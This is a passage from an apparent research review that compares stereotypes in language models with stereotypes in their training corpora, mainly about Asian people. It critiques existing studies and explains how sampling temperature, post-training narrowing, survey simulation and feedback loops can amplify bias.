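A study without the edit can show that a model's association is stronger than the one in its corpus, but not where the model's association came from.

### How to test one stereotype

A study could test for amplification of the belief that Asian people are quiet, which fits the results of both Törnberg and Siddique and colleagues. The 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model would suit this test, because its corpus is public and it is small enough for a well-funded university group to train several times. The standard version also learned from only about 300 billion of The Pile's 334 billion tokens. The unused tenth is similar text that the model can't have memorised, as long as researchers remove anything that also appears in the rest.

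Researchers would search the unused text for passages that introduce a Chinese, Korean, Indian or Filipino American and then describe the person. They would compare these with passages about Irish, Italian, Greek and Polish Americans, because writers also state those backgrounds explicitly, whereas few write "white American". Using several comparison groups matters because some have their own stereotypes. Italian Americans, for example, have a reputation for being talkative, which could make any other group look quiet. The researchers would then match the two sets by genre, the person's occupation and the subject of the passage, as Field and colleagues matched biographies.

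Next, the researchers would cut each passage just after it introduces the person and have the model continue it. Every opening would then have two endings, one by a human writer and one by the model. Before scoring, they would replace the group's name with a blank in both, so that it couldn't sway a classifier or a human rater. The raters would mark each ending as describing the person as quiet, outgoing or neither, without knowing whether a human or the model wrote it.

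The test would need many passages. Suppose writers describe 6% of Asian Americans and 3% of other people as quiet, an odds ratio of 2.06. With 5,000 passages about each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.7 to 2.5. Even if the researchers knew the model's odds ratio exactly, they could reliably detect amplification only if that ratio were about 2.7 or higher. They would also need to repeat the test with several copies of the model trained from different random seeds, and report results for each Asian group separately where there were enough passages.

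For the edited-data test, researchers would take a copy of the model saved late in training and finish training it three times. The first run would use the original text. For the second, they would swap group names in some of the sentences that call someone quiet or outgoing, until Asian Americans and the other groups were equally likely to be called quiet. For the third, they would use swaps to double the odds ratio. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) used this approach for gender, building two sets of Wikipedia sentences that were identical except for the swapped words.

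Swapping ethnic groups is harder than swapping pronouns. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) replaced racial terms and names with random ones from another group, and acknowledges that this method was simple and that names may be a poor indicator of race. If an edit calls a woman Greek but leaves in that she grew up in Seoul and speaks Korean at home, the passage still describes a Korean American. Researchers would have to limit the swaps to passages that contain no other clues to the person's background.

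Editing only the text used at the end of training is enough to show that the text influences the stereotype, but most of the model's training text would still be unedited. To measure how strongly the model responds, researchers would need to train smaller models from scratch on each version of the corpus. They could then plot the logarithm of each model's odds ratio against that of its text. A slope of 1 would mean that a change in the text's log odds ratio produces an equal change in the model's, and a steeper slope would mean that the models amplify the change. If a model still described Asian Americans as quiet after the edit had removed the association, it would probably have learned the stereotype from subtler cues, such as scenes in which an Asian character never speaks.

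## What comparisons of models with their training text have found

Only a few researchers have measured the same bias in both training text and a model trained on it. The most thorough study, on gender and occupation, found that a model was more stereotyped than its training text, but the researchers' way of counting could account for much of the difference. The studies that include Asian people are mostly about disease, and none covers stereotypes such as being quiet, good at maths or foreign.

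### Women and men at work

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared OLMo 7B, an early Olmo model, with Dolma, its three-trillion-token training corpus. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted how often words for women and words for men appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. They then gave the model and two post-trained versions of it 23 prompts per occupation, most of them neutral openings like "On a typical day, the engineer", and collected over three million answers.

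The team measured each occupation's distance from parity, which runs from 0 for an even split to 0.5 for a job with only one gender.

| | Average distance from parity | A job with this score |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | 75% one gender |
| OLMo 7B, base model | 0.35 | 85% one gender |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 71% one gender |
| After preference training | 0.25 | 75% one gender |

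Taken at face value, the base model amplified the bias by 10 points. The increase appeared in most fields. Computing and mathematics went from 0.32 in Dolma to 0.37 in the base model's answers, and farming, fishing and forestry from 0.21 to 0.35.

The study meets several of the conditions for a claim of amplification. It compares a base model with that model's own corpus and uses a huge number of passages. The result also hardly depends on the choice of prompt or on how the team sampled the model's words, which together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often the answers featured women.

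But the team measured gender differently in the corpus and in the answers. In Dolma, they counted gendered words sentence by sentence. They kept a model's answer only if all its gendered words referred to the same gender.

That filter can make a model appear to amplify bias when it doesn't. Suppose men make up 75% of the people mentioned with an occupation, both in the corpus and in the model's answers. If every answer mentions two people, each chosen independently, 56.25% of answers mention two men, 6.25% mention two women and 37.5% mention one of each. The filter removes the mixed answers. Of those left, 90% are about men, so the measured distance from parity rises from 0.25 to 0.40 even though the model's answers match the corpus exactly. The filter's actual effect was probably smaller, because many real answers are about only one person and the filter doesn't distort those, but the gap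 to be explained is only 0.10. Applying the same filter to passages of similar length from Dolma would show how much of that gap is real.

The model's answers and the web pages also differ in whom they describe. The prompts make the engineer the main character, so "he" in the answer usually means the engineer. But a sentence on a web page like "She waited two hours for the plumber" counts as a link between women and plumbing, even though "she" is not the plumber. Such pronouns move Dolma's figures towards its overall mix of women and men, which hides part of the stereotype in the text and makes the model look more biased by comparison. Most of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification disappeared when researchers matched captions to prompts, but Thaler and colleagues did no such matching.

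Part of the increase may also come from a general shift towards men rather than stronger stereotypes about particular jobs. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with words for women in Dolma, so a model that wrote about men slightly more often in every job would score higher on average. Personal care, one of the few fields that leans female in Dolma, fits this explanation because its distance from parity fell from 0.08 to 0.02, while construction's rose from 0.37 to 0.43.

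The study's amplification score is the average change in women's share, so it can't distinguish a general shift in that share from a stronger stereotype. A drop from 85% to 75% women among homemakers would weaken a stereotype, while a drop from 13% to 3% among builders would strengthen one, but both would score −10 points.

The preference-trained model's figure is also misleading because it equals Dolma's, even though Dolma underrepresents women in most occupations and the model overrepresents them. In healthcare support, for example, Dolma and the base model were both within 0.02 of an even split, while the preference-trained model was off by 0.37. The post-training data may explain the shift. In the fine-tuning examples, 39% of the gendered words near occupations were female, and in the preference data, the preferred answers were more balanced than the rejected ones. However, the team gave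 the post-trained models questions and the base model unfinished sentences, so some of the difference may come from the prompts.

Occupations with more women in the Dolma training corpus also had more women in the base model's answers, whatever the prompt or sampling method. This is good evidence that the model learned the gender pattern from its training text, but weaker evidence that it exaggerated the pattern.

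### Asian people and disease

The yellow peril stereotype blames Asian people for outbreaks of disease, so a model that exaggerated links between Asian people and illness could reinforce it. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) looked for such links in The Pile by counting how often 89 diseases appeared within the same 250-token stretch as words for six ethnic groups. They tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on The Pile, on sentences like "Diabetes patients are usually Asian in America". For each disease, they ranked the groups by each model's average score for them across ten wordings of the sentence.

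The models' rankings agreed poorly with those in The Pile. White people ranked first in The Pile for 87 of the 89 diseases, while the models ranked either White or Black people first. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for nearly every disease, but in The Pile Indigenous people held that place for 86 diseases. The models' rankings had almost no relation to how common the diseases actually are in each group, and were usually somewhat closer to the rankings in The Pile.

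Llama 3 70B always ranked Asian people first, whereas the models trained on The Pile rarely did. Chen and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B's rankings of five groups with The Pile and with US health statistics for 15 diseases, six of which are in the table. The percentages, calculated from the team's counts, are Asian people's share of all mentions of the five groups near a mention of the disease.

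| Disease | Asian share in The Pile | Asian rank in The Pile | Asian rank by real prevalence | Asian rank in Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver failure | 12.6% | 3rd | 3rd (tied) | 1st |
| Diabetes | 10.7% | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| COVID-19 | 8.3% | 3rd | 5th | 1st |
| Arthritis | 7.5% | 3rd | 5th | 1st |
| Mental illness | 6.3% | 5th | 5th | 1st |
| Deafness | 4.5% | 4th | 4th | 1st |

Llama ranked Asian people first for all 15 diseases, including arthritis and deafness, and Hispanic people last for all 15. It probably gives "Asian" a higher probability than "Hispanic" in this kind of sentence, whatever the disease. The result is therefore weak evidence of enormous amplification or, in the case of COVID-19, of the stereotype that spread during the pandemic. The Pile is also the wrong baseline for Llama 3, which was not trained on The Pile alone.

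Results in other languages also suggest that wording affects the rankings more than the disease does. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B, a base model, put Asian people first for 86 of the 89 diseases in English and for all 89 in Chinese, but for none in Spanish or French. In French, it put Black people first every time. If the model had learned a stable association between particular diseases and Asian patients, its rankings should have been similar across languages.

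Comparing one disease with another cancels out a model's general preference for the word "Asian". In The Pile, the odds that a mention refers to Asian people are about three times as high near liver failure as near deafness. If a model's preference for "Asian" rose by more than that from deafness to liver failure, the model would have amplified the association. Rankings can't show this, but Chen and colleagues published their counts and the models' scores, so other researchers could do the calculation for Pythia. The result would still be rough, because the counts don't distinguish White patients from white blood cells.

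In the Pile, COVID-19 ranks in the middle of the 15 diseases for its share of Asian mentions, below diabetes and high blood pressure. At least in this corpus, which dates from 2020, words for Asian people were not unusually common near mentions of the disease.

Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, report what seems to be a clearer case. They counted words for ethnic groups within 100-word windows around mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, a 1.2-trillion-token corpus designed to resemble the training text of Meta's first Llama model. They compared the counts with the demographics of real US patients and of the fictional patients GPT-4 generated when asked for a case of each disease. Asian people were slightly overrepresented near mentions of hepatitis B in the text and greatly overrepresented in GPT-4's cases of the disease.

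Asian people have a high rate of tuberculosis in the United States, yet words for them were underrepresented near mentions of the disease in RedPajama. GPT-4 nevertheless made a relatively large share of its tuberculosis patients Asian. A model can therefore show an association more strongly than word counts would suggest because it has learned a fact. For example, one sentence saying that tuberculosis is more common among Asian Americans adds very little to the count, but it states the association explicitly. Hansen and colleagues similarly suggest that models may learn strong associations from a small portion of the text or through intermediate ideas such as poverty.

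Neither GPT-4 result can establish amplification, because OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on. RedPajama probably overlaps with GPT-4's training data, but GPT-4 may have learned from medical texts that RedPajama lacks. GPT-4's post-training could also have strengthened or weakened these associations.

Soetan avoided the problem of an unknown corpus by comparing ClinicalBERT with the hospital notes used for its later training. Of the nine significant differences between Asian patients and White men in the model's predictions, six were in the same direction as in the notes, compared with only three of 15 for Black patients. But a matching direction doesn't show how the differences compare in size. Six matches out of nine are also not good evidence that the model reproduced the pattern in the notes, because nine coin flips would produce at least six heads about a quarter of the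 time.

There was also very little text to compare with. Soetan gives each word's frequency per 10,000 tokens, and every frequency for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76. A single occurrence must therefore correspond to a frequency of 4.76, so the notes counted for Asian patients contained only about 2,100 tokens.

Soetan lists 17 of the 32 significant results individually, including two for Asian patients, "agitated" for men and "requested" for women. Both count as contradictions because the model gave the words a higher probability for these patients than for White men, although neither word appears in the Asian patients' notes. But even if doctors used these words equally often for Asian and White patients, each word would be missing from such a small sample of Asian patients' notes about 40% of the time. The contradictions may therefore come from the size of the sample.

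### Favouring "we" over "they"

Psychologists have long found that people speak well of their own group and badly of outsiders. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models do the same, without naming any ethnic group. They had 56 models, most of them base models, complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and collected 2,000 usable sentences from each model. They took human sentences with the same openings from four training corpora, including C4 and The Pile, and scored both sets with the same sentiment classifier.

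| | Human sentences | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a positive sentence after "We are", relative to "They are" | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| Odds of a negative sentence after "They are", relative to "We are" | 1.70 | 2.15 |

The models showed both biases somewhat more strongly than the human sentences did. But when Hu and colleagues tested each model separately, 44 of the 56 did not differ significantly from the human average in favouring "we", and 42 did not differ significantly in hostility to "they". The researchers conclude that the models' biases are similar to people's.

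However, a lack of significant differences is weak evidence of equality. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the odds ratio for favouring "we" was 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.63 to 2.36. That interval is consistent with both exact reproduction of the human figure and considerable amplification.

The Pythia results as a group suggest some amplification. In the figures for each model from a 2023 version of Hu and colleagues' study, all eight Pythia models scored above the human average on both measures. Only one of the 16 differences, the smallest model's hostility to "they", was statistically significant. Eight out of eight would be rare if the models were equally likely to fall above or below the average. But the models all learned from the same text, and the researchers compared them all with the same human sentences, so a single quirk in those sentences could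 put every model on the same side.

The human average is also only an approximate baseline. It pools four corpora, while Pythia was trained on The Pile alone. For OLMo 7B, which scored 3.01 on hostility to "they", the four corpora did not include its full training corpus, Dolma. The models' prompts also lack the context that surrounds the human text. On a website, "They are" usually follows a sentence that establishes who or what "they" are, and the subject may well be an object, such as a pair of shoes. When a model is given only "They are", its continuations may be about people more often. This difference in subject alone could produce a gap in hostility.

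Hu and colleagues also changed the training text, which none of the studies of occupations or disease did. When they trained several small models further on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats, the odds ratio for hostility to "they" rose from 1.83 to 6.50. The researchers then retrained the smallest GPT-2 model on the same tweets without the positive sentences about "we" and the negative sentences about "they". Both favoritism toward "we" and hostility to "they" returned to about their original level or lower. Removing only one kind of sentence had a smaller effect.

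This is strong evidence that training text can cause a bias. But the experiment, like the pronoun edit in Pythia, did not compare the models with their training text, so it can't show amplification.

*Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (2023) studied nationality bias, which is closer to the subject of Asian stereotypes. It measured how positive the sentences mentioning each nationality were in BERT's training text, and how positively BERT represented each nationality. The two had a correlation of 0.59, so the text explains about a third of the variation in the model's bias. This supports the claim that models learn such attitudes from text, but a correlation can't show whether the model exaggerated the differences in the text.

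### How the studies measure up

No study meets all the conditions. The last column lists the most important ones that each study leaves unmet.

| Study | Groups and association | Training text | Models | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler and colleagues | Women and men in 220 occupations | Dolma | OLMo 7B | Base model further from parity than the corpus (0.35 against 0.25) | Matched passages; the same counting method for both; several training runs; edited text |
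| Chen and colleagues | Six ethnic groups and 89 diseases | The Pile | Pythia and Mamba; Llama 3 and others | Rankings agree poorly with the text; Llama 3 always ranks Asian people first | A measure of size; a correction for common words; matched passages; edited text |
| Hansen and colleagues | Ethnic groups and 18 diseases | RedPajama | GPT-4 | Link between Asian people and hepatitis B much stronger in GPT-4 than in the text | The model's own corpus; a base model; matched passages; edited text |
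| Soetan | Four ethnic groups and words about patients' behaviour | Hospital notes | ClinicalBERT | Six of nine differences for Asian patients match the notes in direction | A measure of size; enough text; the corpus from BERT's earlier training; edited text |
| Hu and colleagues | "We" and "they" | Four corpora | 56 models | Biases slightly stronger than in human text on average, but most models not significantly different | A specific group; each model's own corpus; matched contexts |
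| *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* | Nationalities and positive sentiment | BERT's training text | BERT | Correlation of 0.59 | A measure of size on a common scale; a specific stereotype; edited text |

The results also don't give a general rate of amplification that could be applied to Asian people. OLMo 7B looks more biased on gender than its training text does, and the models in the "we" and "they" study look slightly more biased than theirs on average. Pythia and Mamba rank ethnic groups differently from The Pile, but the differences don't consistently strengthen or weaken the associations in it. Even within one model, the gap between model and text varies by field of work. A finding about female engineers therefore can't be assumed to hold for Asian engineers.

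### The missing comparison

No study seems to have measured a stereotype about Asian people's character or foreignness in both a corpus and a model trained on it. Researchers tend instead to infer the text's contents from the models' output. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), for example, examined the personalities that three models gave to AI companions of different ethnicities. In all three models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B, Asian companions had the highest share of high scores for submissiveness. Because the developers used different training data and safety measures, the study suggests that the association is deeply embedded in pretraining data.

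Web text is a reasonable guess for the source of the association, because it is what the three models most obviously have in common, but they could also have picked it up in post-training, from examples that other models wrote. Even if the association does come from web text, agreement between the models can't show whether they made it stronger, because they would agree whether they all copied the web faithfully or all exaggerated it.

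Other recent work with public corpora addresses different questions. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) searches Dolma for documents that mention a culture together with one of its symbols, to judge whether OLMo 7B memorised the pairing. This can help identify where an association came from, but not whether the model shows it more strongly than the text does. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows bias as it emerges during training, which is more relevant to whether the bias lasts.

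Researchers could adapt Thaler and colleagues' method to Asian people, and the team suggests occupational stereotypes of minorities for further work. The main obstacle is that writers mention ethnicity much less often than gender. In RedPajama, Hansen and colleagues found that 43% of disease mentions had a gender term nearby, but only 8% had a racial term nearby. Asian people accounted for 5.6% of the racial mentions, so roughly one disease mention in 200 had a term for them nearby.

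If occupations are similar, 100,000 mentions of engineers would include about 460 with a word for Asian people nearby. That is enough for a rough estimate of how the text describes Asian engineers, but not for separate estimates for Korean, Indian and Filipino engineers. The public corpora are far larger than that sample and contain many more passages about common occupations. The models trained on them are also available.

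## How a model can become more stereotyped than its training text

Next-word training penalises a model for giving a word too much probability as well as too little, which should discourage it from exaggerating stereotypes. A model can still exaggerate them, partly because no model learns its text perfectly. The rest of the explanation is what happens after pretraining: how software turns the model's probabilities into words, how post-training changes those probabilities, what people ask the model to do, and whether later models learn from its output. Researchers have studied all of these, but mostly with gender, politics or artificial groups rather than stereotypes of Asian people.

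### Why a perfect learner would only reproduce

A model's average penalty for a word has two parts:

average penalty = *H*(*p*) + *KL*(*p*‖*q*)

Here *p* is how often each word comes next in the text, and *q* is the probability the model gives it. *H*(*p*) depends only on how varied the text is, so training can't reduce it. *KL*(*p*‖*q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty for getting the frequencies wrong, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

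In the corpus where the Chinese neighbour is an engineer 30 times out of 100, the lowest possible average penalty is 0.611. A model that raises the figure to 45 out of 100 has an average penalty of 0.658. It exaggerates the association by half, but its penalty rises by only 0.047, or 8%, and only on passages like this one. Text about Asian engineers is a tiny part of any corpus, so training does little to correct such errors. This explains why a model might be inaccurate, but not why its errors would favour the stereotype.

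*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) proves a limit on these errors. The chance that two answers to the same prompt match, which is high when a model keeps repeating itself, can differ between the model and the text by at most the square root of *KL*. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which also limits the error in any single share to √(*KL*/2). For an extra penalty of 0.047, that is about 15 points, so the error in the example is close to the largest possible for that penalty. To guarantee an error of at most one point, the extra penalty would have to be 0.0002 or less.

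Random errors can also make models look biased. Suppose the text splits evenly between two words, and two training runs produce models that split 60/40 and 40/60. Their average matches the text, but a measure based on distance from parity would count both as amplifying bias, even though they lean in opposite directions.

Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on artificial languages and found that some were less varied than their training text and others more varied. They also tested four instruction-tuned models on survey questions. Three typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents did, but all four came close to the human level after enough further training on real answers. Next-word training therefore does not inevitably produce repetitive output.

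Even a model that has learned the exact word probabilities in its training text matches that text's proportions only if the software picks words at random according to those probabilities. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of female health workers who could be doctors or nurses, two-thirds of whom are labeled "nurse" in the training data. A system that always gives the most likely label calls all of these women nurses, while one that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the original proportion.

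### Favouring likely words

Most chatbot software has a setting called temperature, *T*, which changes the probabilities before a word is drawn:

new probability of *x* = *p*(*x*)^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*(*y*)^(1/*T*)

The sum runs over all possible words *y*. At *T* = 1, the probabilities stay the same, while lower temperatures favour words that were already likely. Suppose a model describing an Asian character gives "quiet" a probability of 60% and "outgoing" 40%.

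| Temperature | "Quiet" | "Outgoing" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

The stereotype gets stronger even though the model hasn't changed. Other settings have similar effects. Top-*p* sampling, for example, chooses only from the most likely words that together reach a set probability, such as 90%.

But these settings favour whatever is most common, which may not be the stereotype. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model makes 30% of its engineer characters Asian, 50% White and 20% from another group. At a temperature of 0.5, the Asian share falls to 24% and the White share rises to 66%. At 0.2, the Asian share is only 7%. A low temperature can therefore remove most Asian engineers from a model's output even when its training text associates Asian people with engineering. This could contribute to the surplus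 of White characters that Shieh and colleagues found in models' stories, though they didn't test this explanation.

The effect is different again for rare traits. If a model describes 6% of Asian Americans and 3% of other people as quiet, a temperature of 0.7 lowers those figures to about 1.9% and 0.7%. The odds ratio rises from 2.1 to 2.8, which counts as amplification, but readers see fewer quiet Asian characters, and the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to about 1.2.

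The effect may be small in practice. Thaler and colleagues found that sampling settings made little difference to how often OLMo 7B's answers featured women. Researchers could test whether the same is true of Asian stereotypes by running one model at several temperatures. When sampling exaggerates a stereotype, the original imbalance still comes from web text, but whoever runs the model can change the setting that causes the exaggeration.

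### Leaning on the easiest clue

A model may also rely too heavily on a person's group because the group is easier to recognise than anything else about them. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on image classifiers in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They randomly sorted the categories in standard picture collections into two classes, "positive" and "negative", and trained models to tell the classes apart. They created artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures, which made each picture's group easy to recognise.

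The team controlled the bias by inverting a larger share of the negative pictures than of the positive ones, for example 80% versus 20%. This made inversion a useful but unreliable clue to the class. The models exaggerated the link between inversion and class, most of all early in training, when they had learned to spot inversion but not yet to recognize what the pictures showed.

To check the explanation, Hall and colleagues swapped the two tasks, so the models had to detect inversion and the picture's contents defined the group. This made the group harder to recognise than the class, and the models dampened the bias early in training. The researchers also blended pairs of photographs, one determining the class and the other the group. The models dampened the bias when the group photograph was faint, and increasingly amplified the bias as that photograph became more visible than the other.

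Language models could well have a similar weakness. A phrase like "Korean American" names a character's group explicitly, while the character's personality may emerge only from a few lines of dialogue. A model that misses those cues has little except the group to base its predictions on. If a surname is the only sign that a character is Korean, the model might miss the group and show a weaker stereotype than the text. Both possibilities are guesses by analogy, since Hall and colleagues studied only images and say that language models need their own study.

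The analogy is also limited because the classifiers always gave their likeliest answer. At the setting above, 80% of inverted pictures are negative, so a classifier that used only the inversion would label all of them negative. A language model that used only a character's ethnicity, and sampled words at the probabilities it had learned, would reproduce the text's average for that group. It could still stereotype individuals, for example by making a Korean woman shy just after a scene in which she entertains a whole party. But it would need a low temperature, or something similar, to use the stereotype more often than the text does.

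The experiments also suggest that better training text would help even where the exaggeration comes from the model. The models showed no amplification when inversion was unrelated to class. Beyond a certain amount, more training data also reduced amplification. Networks that were very small or very large for the task tended to amplify more than those in between.

### Narrowing during post-training

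Preference training can exaggerate small differences enormously. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what the usual methods aim for when people disagree about which of two answers is better. If a share *p* of raters prefer an answer, the ideal result of training gives that answer a probability proportional to

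*π*₀ × *p*^(1/*β*)

where *π*₀ is its probability before preference training. The number *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour, and developers typically choose a value between 0.01 and 0.1. At *β* = 0.1, the formula raises the raters' preferences to the tenth power. If the two answers start out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer one of them, the model ends up giving that answer 99.9999% of the time.

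Even if only 52% of raters prefer a story with a modest Asian doctor to one with a boastful Asian doctor, the modest doctor appears in 69% of stories under the same formula at *β* = 0.1, and in nearly all of them at 0.01. The raters need not be prejudiced. They may find the familiar version easier to read. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that raters tend to prefer answers that a base model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Such preferences could make a common pattern in web text almost universal in a chatbot's answers.

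These figures are for the end point of ideal training, which real training usually doesn't reach. Still, Slocum and colleagues saw the narrowing when they trained a 7-billion-weight model on a standard set of human preferences and asked it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The doctor often had the same name, gender and relationship to the patient. Raising the temperature to 1.4 brought back some variety but also filled the stories with garbled words.

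Narrowing makes one answer dominate, but that answer is not necessarily a stereotype. In both of the ordinary stories that the researchers print, the doctor is a woman called Amelia, which is repetitive but hardly matches the stereotype of doctors as men. Depending on the raters and the examples, a model might make every Asian character a shy programmer or make every one a confident firefighter.

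Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 through its post-training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One version, which learned to reason at length from examples by two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and only 4% more in preference training. Another version, whose fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources, lost 38% during fine-tuning and a further 23% in preference training. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety on average.

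The change is easy to miss because the wording stays varied. On prompts for creative writing, a batch of 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of about seven different stories, while a batch from the post-trained models contained fewer than three. The post-trained models used a wider range of phrases, though, and a model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. On other tasks, some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers.

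Karouzos and colleagues found that much of the narrowing comes from post-training examples, many of which other models wrote, so cleaner web text would not prevent it. They did not measure stereotypes, but researchers could use the same series of Olmo models to see whether Asian characters become more alike at each training stage.

### Treating identity as decisive

Companies and researchers sometimes have language models answer surveys in place of people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested four models from Anthropic and Meta on questions from two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. In each prompt for the American survey, the model had to predict a real respondent's answer from that person's age, sex, race, education, region and politics.

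The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in answers each characteristic explained:

*η*² = variation between groups / total variation

The value is 0 if someone's group gives no information about their answer and 1 if it determines the answer. By this measure, the models exaggerated the link between politics and attitudes to gender roles roughly sixfold. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's answers and up to 67% in the models'. These are extreme cases, and the median excess on the American survey was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. More capable models did no better than the smallest one.

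Part of the exaggeration may come from asking for a prediction. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement, and the two groups are the same size. Politics then explains 1% of the variation in their answers. If a forecaster who knows these percentages is asked to "predict how this specific person would answer", as the prompt did, the best guess is "agree" for every conservative and "disagree" for every liberal. Politics then explains 100% of the variation in the forecasts, even though the forecaster knows that the groups barely differ.

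The researchers also asked the models for the probability of each answer. This brought the models' overall distributions much closer to the real ones, but most of the exaggeration of differences between groups remained, so asking for a best guess probably doesn't fully explain it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly finds that models can state how answers should be distributed but fail to produce that distribution when asked for one answer at a time, and traces this failure to post-training.

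The same process could turn a small real difference between Asian Americans and other people into a caricature. If a slim majority of Asian American customers preferred a product, a model asked to play 100 of them might have nearly all of them prefer it. But the study's most striking results concern politics, education and country rather than race. Some of the exaggeration may already be in web text, but the forecaster example shows that a system could produce caricatures even from accurate text.

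### Guessing what other people think

Models may stereotype a group more when asked what it thinks than when asked to answer as one of its members. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* tested this with inkblots and abstract paintings, which have no agreed meaning. Three hundred people wrote down the objects, ideas and feelings the pictures brought to mind. Other people predicted what two contrasting groups would write, such as men and women or Republicans and Democrats. Two models did both tasks, writing their own associations in the role of a member of each group.

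The researchers then had a model guess from the words alone which group they belonged to. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the range of GPT-4o mini's accuracy across five pairs of groups.

| Who wrote the words | Correct guesses, own reactions | Correct guesses, predictions about groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49–60% | 65–78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51–77% | 85–100% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 60–81% | 79–97% |

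People's own reactions varied little by group, but their predictions exaggerated the differences between groups. The models' predictions separated the groups even more sharply and differed in content from both people's reactions and the models' own reactions. The researchers call this "stereotype hallucination" because the models seemed to produce new differences instead of exaggerating real ones. Further training on the participants' actual answers did not stop it.

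The design probably contributed to these results. The instructions for the prediction task falsely told both people and models that research had found significant differences between the groups. If that were true, two contrasting lists would be a reasonable answer. The comparison is also between hundreds of people and repeated answers from one model, and repetitive answers are easier to sort into groups even if no single answer is extreme.

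None of the five pairs involved ethnicity, but the finding matters for Huang's job experiment, which also asked about other people's beliefs. If models exaggerate most on such questions, their answers don't reliably show how often they would portray an engineer as Asian in an ordinary story.

It is also unclear how far web text is responsible. If the web has no record of how men and women reacted to these particular pictures, the models can't have copied those reactions from it. They more likely applied general stereotypes from their training to a new situation. A search of the training text for the exact association would then find nothing, even though the stereotypes behind it came from that text.

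### Training on model-written text

These effects could build up if developers train new models on the output of old ones. Developers already do this on purpose, and it is increasingly likely to happen by accident as model output makes up more of the web. Bender and colleagues warned about this feedback loop.

A loop does not have to run out of control. Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit for a simple case. Suppose that each new model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most *δ*, and that each round adds *m* new examples made by people and *k* made by the latest model. The total drift from the original human data can then never exceed

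*δ* × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

If models make half of the new examples, the limit is 2*δ*, and if they make four-fifths, it is 5*δ*. With no new human examples, there is no limit. The proof assumes that the human examples stay the same, so it doesn't cover people who read stereotyped text and then write more of it.

The size of *δ* matters a great deal. In one experiment, Taori and Hashimoto trained an image classifier on pictures of activities in which 70% of the people were women. The first model already labelled 90% of them as women, so the limit did not constrain how far the bias could grow. After 16 rounds in which models labelled four-fifths of the new pictures, the figure was 97%. For activities dominated by men, the share labelled as men rose in the same way.

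They then tried text, training a small GPT-2 model on examples that were four-fifths model-written. Of the original human passages, 23% were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. When the software drew words at close to their learned probabilities, the figure was still 14.5% after 13 rounds. When it instead searched for the most likely passage, toxicity fell to 11.5%, but the loop made the text much more repetitive and raised the average number of quotation marks from 2.5 to 5.7.

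*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* gives the clearest evidence that repeatedly training a model on its own output can strengthen a social bias in text. The researchers first trained a model with half a billion weights on 27,752 short, human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote replacements for the next round, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of each real biography or by writing new biographies after seeing three examples. The researchers tested both training the same model throughout and starting from a fresh copy each round.

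To measure bias, they had the model choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician, and compared its accuracy for men and women. The table shows the typical gap in percentage points across professions.

| Text used in later rounds | At the start | Highest | After the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Continued biographies, same model | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
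| Continued biographies, fresh copy each round | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies, same model | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| New biographies, fresh copy each round | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The human-only row shows that repeated training alone did not widen the gap, so the model-written text must have. Many of the changes followed familiar stereotypes. For instance, after the same model was trained on continued biographies, its accuracy was 43 points higher for female nurses than for male nurses, up from 9.

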